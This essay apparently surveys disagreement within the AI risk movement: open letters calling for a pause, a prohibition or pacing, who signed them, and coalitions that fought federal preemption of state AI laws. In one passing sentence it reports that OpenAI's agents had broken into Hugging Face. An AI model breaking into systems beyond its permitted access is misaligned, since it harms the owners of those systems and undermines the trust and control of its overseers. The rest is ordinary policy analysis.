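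Disagreements like these should shrink when people compare evidence, and in at least one case they did. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements in private until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions "converged a lot". Both were volunteers who had debated this way before, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people.

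People who agreed on every forecast could still hold different **moral views on taking part** in AI development. Such differences were prominent when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In an exchange that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces, the commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about the greater good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thought both sides were right. In his view, the old policy was unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do, but the company should still answer for breaking its word.

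Values can also give people a reason to oppose delay. In the pseudonymous post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate risk of extinction but thinks it would be worse never to develop superintelligence. wolajacy believes a pause would probably lead to that outcome, because investment drives progress in the short run and frightened investors would not easily restore lost momentum. Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with the death of his father from a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

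**Institutional interest** is the hardest cause to measure. Many cynics think AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get governments to ban their competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the leaders now giving these warnings gave them before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

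This defends the diagnosis well but does much less to support the remedy, because a chief executive can sincerely fear catastrophe and still prefer solutions that leave his company in business. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may well be right, but he was always likely to favour a remedy that preserved commercial advantage.

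Self-interest predicts individual views only loosely. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in safety research and good estimates of risk. Halberstadt, who defends taking jobs at AI companies, says his own alternative is an ordinary software job. Decker's post carried a recruiting advertisement for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and he promised that his views were independent of the sponsorship. Readers can't check that promise, or most other claims about motive in this dispute, including the hostile ones.

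Very little of the split, then, is about which remedy would be best if people could choose one. Alexander and Mowshowitz both put a global pause first, and Mowshowitz writes that the practical differences between them are smaller than they look. They disagree mostly about what will happen to the careful companies if the pause does not come, as do Alexander and Irving. Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about what should happen next, but mainly because of a hidden difference in diagnosis, over how many years alignment needs. Buterin and Pace come closest to disagreeing with the others purely over the remedy, because they object to racing itself as well as to its likely results. Even so, Pace's comparisons assume that the careful company's AI would be about as deadly as anyone else's. This judgement is based on what about a dozen prolific writers have published, and people who never post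 on LessWrong may disagree for other reasons.

The kinds of disagreement also differ in what could settle them. If a frontier developer first wrote down what it expected its competitors to do, then tried Irving's pause for three months, Alexander and Irving would both learn from the result. Pace, who would condemn the developer for racing at all, would have much less reason to change his mind.

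## What open letters ask for and who signs them

The argument over stopping alone involved a few writers who know one another's views well, but tens of thousands of other people have taken a public position on AI risk only by signing a text that somebody else wrote. Four of these texts, from 2023 to 2026, differ widely in how fully they describe the danger and the remedy. Comparing them roughly tests an assumption that campaigners often act on, that the more exactly a text spells out the remedy, the fewer people will sign it.

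### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any more powerful model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

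Most of the letter proposes remedies. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The shorter part on the dangers describes companies racing to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control, and raises questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. People who worried about only one of these dangers still had a reason to sign.

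According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by 31 March, and the total reached 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The letter had leaked early, and pranksters added some false names before the institute improved its checks.

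The real signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Nate Soares. At least two DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

Critics attacked both the letter's proposed remedy and its account of the risks. TIME reported that many thought the remedy implausible, and Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The institute answered that a limit on training compute could define "more powerful than GPT-4". AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, effects on work and safety were risks, but not in the way the letter implied. Gebru and her co-authors replied more sharply, even though the institute had cited their paper in the letter's first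 footnote.

### What the signatures meant

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through online forms. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

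Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong request. Most did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

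They signed because they wanted somebody to pay attention. All of them thought companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped to reach three audiences:

- **Developers.** Many sympathised with the people building the models and blamed competition. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
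- **The public.** Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Their worries were mostly about the near future, including false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, the concentration of power and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data. Most mentioned job losses. A few feared extinction. The software researcher James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4. The only remedy they agreed on was some significant regulation of AI. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT, with varying certainty, raised the possibility of treating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons, while Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

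The study has serious limits. It was coursework that had not been peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and biased. Only about a quarter of their emails got a reply, and people with an unusual reason for signing may have been more eager to explain it. They deliberately oversampled MIT. They also approached early signatories, many of whom the institute had personally invited, so the results may not apply to the tens of thousands who signed later. The only non-signatory they report speaking to was Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive, so they could not learn how many people the six-month demand deterred from signing.

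Even so, the study is good evidence that signing a letter can mean much less than agreeing with it. The institute conceded this at the time, writing that not all its signatories agreed "a hundred percent".

### One sentence about extinction

Ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the danger of human extinction by AI should be a "global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposes no remedy. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let people who took those risks seriously know how many others did too.

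Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed this time, along with hundreds of other experts. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer, a vice president at Google, Bill Gates and several Chinese academics. Geoffrey Hinton also signed. He had just left Google, where he had held back from criticising companies. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that Musk and Wozniak had not signed, and neither had anyone at Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had dismissed warnings of an existential threat.

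Meyer quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warning that in a longer statement the core message can get lost and "people might object to small details". Meyer's own explanation was less flattering, that the sentence made the technology sound powerful without limiting what AI companies could do next.

Other critics disliked the emphasis on extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* includes the objection that industry leaders use such letters to settle who counts as an expert. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that attending only to present harms would be reckless.

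Critics have read a call for a pause into a text that proposed no remedy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), an academic paper on evaluating AI, calls the 2023 texts "the Pause letters", although only one of them mentions a pause. It records the complaint that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. It is fair to ask Altman or Amodei why they did not, but neither had signed a call for a pause.

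This confusion is part of why Mowshowitz regrets having welcomed the pause letter. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he writes that it weakened the better letter that followed, and that opponents used it for years to mock anyone who raised the danger, as if anyone who did so must have wanted a pause in 2023.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a single sentence to call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supported it. A short note above the sentence gives a range of reasons: people becoming economically obsolete, lost freedoms and dignity, threats to national security, and possibly extinction.

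Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported the launch on 22 October 2025. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatories soon afterwards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The list was the most varied of the four. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, names these kinds of people among others:

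- the scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and five Nobel laureates
- Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who are prominent in American right-wing media
- Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- two American evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI
- Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am

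The leaders of the main AI companies were again missing from the signatories. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* pointed out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had each said either that they would slow down if they could or that they wished for more time. On that reading, their public remarks differed little from the statement. The post also called it "awfully convenient" that they thought coordination impossible.

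Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, made the most substantial objection. He thought signatories would not like any working version of the policy, because stopping everyone would take a global organisation with nearly unchecked power. He also said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". The safety condition worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

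Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he thought the drafters had added that condition to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

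Some signatories read it much more mildly. Russell, one of the best known, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The sentence looks like the firmest demand of the four, but it was loose enough to allow that reading.

### Tools for slowing down later

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign. A copy of the list from launch day, 28 July 2026, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask compared slightly later figures with each company's LinkedIn headcount. By his count,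 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

Those percentages are small, but the signatories included senior people such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading names, though OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Mowshowitz found one company conspicuously missing, Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

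The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking only for the tools now, because society "may need the option to buy time", so a reader can agree with the letter and still think that need will never arise. The word "pace" does not commit anyone to a particular speed, and the letter does not name the tools or specify who would decide to use them or on what evidence. Tim Fist, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, added that it lacks evidence that would convince legislators.

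Seventy signatories left public comments on the letter's website, and their views differ widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague David Clyde was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

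Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network talked to many signatories and concluded that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is probably true of most of them, but Clyde and Carroll seem to want something close to a pause.

### Did the wording hide the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters were right to be vague. He praises them for separating preparing to intervene from intervening, for writing "pacing" rather than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", words that already had opponents, and for not spelling out how bad the outcome could be. He would have gone further himself, but believes the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories. Viemccoy, a signatory at OpenAI who does not favour stopping, called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable.

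Nate Soares went through it clause by clause and found it "still softpedaling". His objections and Mowshowitz's replies show fairly precisely what compromises each would accept in exchange for a signature.

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "that outcome is not guaranteed" | A feeble way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation | The softest line in the letter, and he was sad about it |
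| "To realize AI's potential" | Assumes that AI is a good thing needing a little extra care, though wiping us out is also part of its potential | Too harsh, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of today's misbehaving models, while signatories mean machines that could replace humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate and correct |
| "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Makes the problem sound solvable by ordinary methods | These measures are necessary, and people can learn later that they are not enough |
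| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that somebody has the problem under control | Aimed at the White House, by tying the request to existing policy |

Soares called the sentence about losing control of automated research "solid" and welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought the signatories could have written that the world may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", since the word "may" would already have protected them. Mowshowitz agreed that people ought to be able to say this, but believed the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

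Soares and Mowshowitz mostly agree about the danger and about what the letter left out. Soares judges the letter as he would a warning from engineers in a field where lives depend on candour. Mowshowitz judges it as a step towards coordination, which depends on who else has signed. The objection about "emerging risks" seems to me the strongest of the five, because readers and signatories may understand the phrase differently. An official who takes it to mean better cybersecurity could grant the request and do nothing about the risk that many signatories had in mind.

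### Does a specific remedy cost signatures?

| Text | Diagnosis | Remedy | Signatures | Who joined | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | An uncontrolled race, with harms from propaganda to loss of control | Halt of at least six months, then many new rules | 27,565 by May 2023 | Academics, Musk, Wozniak | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Risk of extinction | None | Hundreds at launch | Those three heads, Hinton, Microsoft and Google executives | Musk, Wozniak, Meta |
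| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Economic, political and security harms, possibly extinction | Prohibition until two conditions hold | 71,390 by July 2026 | Religious leaders, celebrities, the American right, retired officials | Musk, Hassabis, Amodei |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated research may outrun human control | Prepare the means to slow down | 1,134 on launch day | Senior staff of four rival companies | SpaceX, and outsiders, who could not sign |

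The text with the most drastic remedy has the most signatures, but the totals are not comparable. Anyone could sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, while the Center for AI Safety sought experts and public figures, and the last letter was open only to employees.

The heads of the leading companies signed texts that did not restrict their businesses, but did not sign the two that would have stopped some of their work. Altman, the clearest case, criticised the pause letter for its remedy and signed the extinction statement ten weeks later, when little else had changed. Ball opposed the prohibition in 2025 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, though by then he worked at OpenAI and the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Events probably also explain some of the change at Meta, which had no signatories in May 2023 and 62 in July 2026.

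Open letters that propose a remedy seem to lose the signatures of the people who would have to carry it out. A bishop or an actor gives up nothing if governments prohibit superintelligence, and may have good reasons to want the ban. This explanation fits the 2025 list of signatories better than the simpler one.

The 2025 statement makes a severe demand but not a precise one. It has no compute threshold, inspectors or penalties, all of which appear in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody has asked signatories such as Bannon and Rice to agree on who may inspect an American data centre. The pause letter asked for much less, but it named a model and a minimum number of months, which gave critics more to dispute. Most AI risk advocates agree on the danger and divide over the remedy, but the 2025 signatories had quite different fears and supported the same remedy.

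Some people refuse to sign even when they agree. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by a user called Ishual and colleagues, describes what happened when they circulated a separate short statement supporting a ban. They sent it mainly to safety researchers outside the frontier companies, and some who shared the view declined. Ishual and colleagues list their reasons:

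- One of the words was ambiguous, or the researcher would have phrased the idea differently.
- The text left out the researcher's own main concern.
- Taking a position on policy needs more thought than stating a technical opinion.
- The text did not explain how anyone would lift the ban.
- The safety community has limited political capital and should save it for after a catastrophe.

The reason about lifting the ban is awkward for drafters, because the superintelligence statement does include conditions for lifting it, and Ball disliked those conditions most. A commenter on the post suggested asking researchers what they would sign before writing anything, and thought the Center for AI Safety had probably worked that way.

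Vardi signed a letter he almost entirely disagreed with, while these researchers would not sign one whose core they accepted. Perhaps safety researchers sign only what they can defend word by word, and others sign to show general support. Neither study reports how many people declined to sign because of a particular phrase. A better test would be to randomly assign similar groups of researchers to receive the same letter with or without a specific remedy, and compare how many sign each version.

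*Pacing the Frontier* attracted a broad group of signatories, but it did not require them to say what a responsible company should do in the meantime. This allowed both Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei, whose company Coxon publicly quit that September, to appear on the launch-day list in July.

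## Building coalitions across the divide

Joining a coalition takes more commitment than signing a letter, because members have to share money, lobbying time and credit with people whose plans they may dislike. Since 2025, AI risk advocates have repeatedly formed coalitions with each other and with trade unions, churches, parents' groups and conservative politicians.

### Linking one cause to another

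Social movement researchers describe two common ways for a movement to reach outsiders. In frame bridging, activists link two compatible but separate causes so that their supporters can act together, as when a group worried about superintelligence joins a union's campaign about AI at work. In frame extension, activists widen their own cause to include issues that matter to the people they hope to recruit, as when the same group starts its own campaign about children and chatbots.

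Benford and Snow suspected that bridging was one of the most common strategies, though few researchers had studied it. One of their examples comes from West Germany in the late 1980s, where activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht studied that campaign and another. They hypothesised that the more problems a frame covers, the more social groups it can address and the more people it can mobilise, as long as people can see a plausible connection between the problems.

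Benford's study of the Austin peace groups and a study of Catholic reformers both found that extension provoked quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and "turf", meaning which organisation an issue belongs to. Leaders do not always control extension. In the American labour movement of the 1860s to 1880s, ordinary supporters widened the cause in ways that leaders disliked, and this could make the movement unstable.

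An AI risk group focused on human extinction should find more allies if it also takes up deepfakes and job losses, but it should expect some of its members to question how these issues relate to extinction.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, states that wanted a share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law in this way.

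The opponents seldom worked together on anything else. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted among them 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, faith leaders and more than 130 advocacy groups. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported the rest of the bill but not a clause that took away their power to protect their citizens. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the House Freedom Caucus, on the right of the Republican party, and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected.

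Three groups in the campaign came from the AI safety world: Encode, which began as a youth organisation; Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group; and the Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research.

The moratorium's opponents had reasons that barely overlapped. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published a list called *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Teamsters union called the moratorium a disaster for working people. The Institute for Family Studies worried about pornographic deepfakes, and Data & Society, a research institute, worried about landlords who set rents by algorithm. Dario Amodei was the only one of the ten to argue from the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI could change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off".

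Encode's entry was about deepfake pornography and fraud against old people, and did not mention catastrophe. The committee's staff chose the quotations, so the selection may not show what each organisation cared about most. But if Encode's entry is typical, even a safety group expected present harms to persuade senators more than future ones would.

The coalition almost lost. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who had campaigned for children's safety online and for musicians, was one of its most important allies. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main champion. It would last five years and would not apply to laws on child safety or on the use of a performer's likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes what happened next:

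1. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.
2. On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders.
3. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office.
4. Late on Monday, Blackburn abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the ban.

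A qualification weakened the compromise because states could lose even an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to critics cited in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the ban. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the pro-market Abundance Institute, explained that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party once they had lost, and that Cruz himself supported the amendment. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against the amendment, opposed the whole budget bill. Chilson called the result a very close win for the ban's opponents.

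### Why the opponents did not need a common plan

Transformer's editor complained on the Monday that the AI safety world "keeps losing every single major policy fight", and a day later it won one. He gave the safety groups a lot of the credit, but thought people who distrust technology companies were mainly responsible. Blackburn had accepted a deal when she believed it protected children and performers, and changed her mind only when she learned that it might not protect them. He bet that a ban on only those state laws that address extreme risks would have passed.

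In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that nobody important to the outcome except the podcaster Joe Rogan had said much publicly about catastrophic risk, though he presumed the worry had some influence in the background. He attributed the decisive opposition to Republicans who feared big technology companies and cared about privacy, copyright, children and bias against conservatives. He was glad the moratorium was removed but thought the debate had been terrible, because neither side offered a long-term plan for governing AI.

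He also explained why such a coalition can win. People who want to pass a good bill have to give their real reasons for it, or they may get a law that does something else. People who want to stop a bad bill can honestly point out every flaw in it, including flaws that matter little to them. Republicans also held only 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four of them were enough to remove the ban if all the Democrats opposed it. One commenter wondered whether the obvious lesson was instead that supporters of a good bill should fill it with things other people want.

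Removing the clause left every state as free to legislate as before. The Teamsters could keep seeking workplace rules, the Institute for Family Studies could seek laws against deepfakes, and Encode could seek safety rules for frontier developers. Nobody had to give up a remedy or endorse anyone else's. Gerhards and Rucht's condition was also easy to meet, because the clause connected rents, pornography and superintelligence: it would have blocked state laws on all three.

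The coalition held when Republicans tried again that winter, this time through the annual defence bill. Shuler (2025), the president of the American labour federation AFL-CIO, warned that states' work to protect people from AI would "come to a screeching halt". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) posted a joint letter from unions on its website. Trump endorsed the plan, but Steve Scalise, the Republican leader who had pushed it in the House, gave up in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups, Bannon, AI safety advocates and leftists like Bernie Sanders among the winners. They had all opposed a ban on state rules "without a strong federal alternative", which left open how they would respond to a ban that came with one.

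### When Congress offered a remedy

Supporters of preemption then tried other routes. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws, and it has contested each later attempt too (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In January, free-market groups including Americans for Prosperity (2026) published a coalition letter of their own on federal preemption, so conservatives were now organised on both sides.

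The industry argues that a company cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Opponents answer that very few of the new laws regulate AI companies, and that states wrote those few to match one another.

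In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would regulate frontier developers and, in exchange, suspend much of the states' power to regulate AI for three years. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, asked party leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported a petition to Trahan from voters in her state, which Encode says gathered over 3,800 signatures.

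The groups' main legal argument drew on the developers' own safety policies. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the "development" of AI. Demand Progress and its allies pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that most safety work happens during training, so a company could claim that almost any rule about how an AI behaves regulates development. In a copy of the letter on the Check My Ads website, the groups add that companies would not have to win such cases, since a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than face years in court. The signatories did think that some of the draft's proposals deserved consideration without the preemption.

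Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would require them to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose new duties on developers in those areas, but would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

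The opponents of the June draft now reacted differently from one another:

- **The Institute for Law & AI.** Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while listing flaws that he wanted fixed.
- **Encode.** Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it a step in the right direction and said that important issues remained.
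- **Public Knowledge.** This consumer group had opposed the June draft and now backed the bill, as Lori Trahan's office announced in *ICYMI*.
- **Americans for Responsible Innovation.** Its president, Brad Carson, still objected to the preemption. State laws would lapse at once and permanently, while the market for auditors would take years to develop.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson also objected that the bill would let developers judge for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks, though the government could halt the release.

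The first two quotations come from *What They're Saying*, a press release by Lori Trahan's office, which naturally collected praise. Still, none of the nine organisations in it is a union. The bill would give the safety groups the audits of frontier developers they had wanted for years. A union that had opposed the June draft would get its state powers back, but little of what it had asked for.

The sponsors seem to have weakened the coalition by meeting its members' objections one at a time. They satisfied Public Knowledge by narrowing the preemption, but what remained applied mostly to the states' frontier safety laws, which the safety groups had won. Bullock and Calvin were inclined to trade those laws for federal ones, but Carson was not, at least until the federal system was working.

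On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a further revision that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws. Amodei wants much the same thing. The sponsors have not released the full text, and someone will have to decide which state laws count as stricter. If the change survives, CCIA and its members will have more reason to oppose the bill than most of the people who defeated the ban in 2025.

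### Unions, churches and opponents of data centres

Some AI risk advocates also tried to build alliances around a positive agenda. On 4 March 2026 a group that included Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups published 34 principles for AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate the effort. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists the five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate accountability. These left room for the concerns of people afraid of superintelligence, religious leaders and trade unionists. Tegmark connected these concerns by saying that companies were in a "race to replace" people.

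This is bridging, and the Future of Life Institute has also tried extension. In 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human. In March, according to its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* page, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI. The agencies and the institute would write a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, both dealing with dangerous AI companion apps. Three years earlier, the institute had asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4.

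Florida received expert help, and the institute gained a working relationship with a prominent Republican and his officials. But a form for reporting harmful chatbots does not slow progress towards superintelligence. The institute could reasonably hope that officials who have dealt with one kind of harm will listen to warnings about another, though it is not yet clear that they will.

Labour groups propose a different remedy. In *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, a group led by the Economic Policy Institute asked for protection from the ways employers use AI, which they say can lead to discrimination, loss of privacy and economic insecurity. They blame employers rather than a race between laboratories. Their agenda doesn't conflict with that of AI safety groups, but the two overlap little. A limit on training compute, for example, would do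 nothing for a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software. In a coalition, unions would contribute members and long-standing allies in Congress, which most AI safety groups lack, and the safety groups would contribute lawyers and researchers who understand the technology.

Opponents of data centres look like more natural allies, since nobody can train a frontier model without one. In December 2025 more than 200 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress to halt the construction of new data centres because of electricity bills, water use and emissions. Sanders made the same demand that month, arguing that a halt would give democracy time to catch up with AI. He had discussed the dangers of AI in public with Geoffrey Hinton a few weeks before. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop construction until Congress passed national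 safeguards.

Opponents of data centres and AI risk advocates could agree on a halt and still want different things from it. The alliance gives the opponents a larger argument, and it gives the advocates people who turn up to local planning meetings. A developer could separate the two groups with a fairly ordinary concession, such as paying for its own power plant and recycling its water. That may satisfy the neighbours, and building in another country certainly would, but neither step addresses the fear of superintelligence.

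Some AI risk advocates have strong reasons not to join a campaign to ban new data centres. Many advocates lead or work for the frontier developers, which are the data centres' customers. Advocates who favour keeping a lead for use at the critical moment would also lose from a ban in the United States alone, because it would shrink the American advantage in computing power. Parrack's case for slowing down depends on that advantage. Even Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who want a slowdown of a decade or more, would let the world's stock of chips keep growing under inspection.

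### What a radical wing does for a moderate one

Radicals whom a coalition would never admit can also help or harm it. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical wing helps or harms its moderate wing. In a 1984 study of the income of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970, he found that outside donors gave far more to the moderate ones as radical groups became prominent. He thought white donors were partly responding to the radicals, though the moderates were also winning famous victories in those years.

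Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change, and registered their analysis of the climate experiment in advance. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the second group's demands or tactics were.

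Participants supported a moderate group more when a second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with it more. Radical demands did not have this effect.

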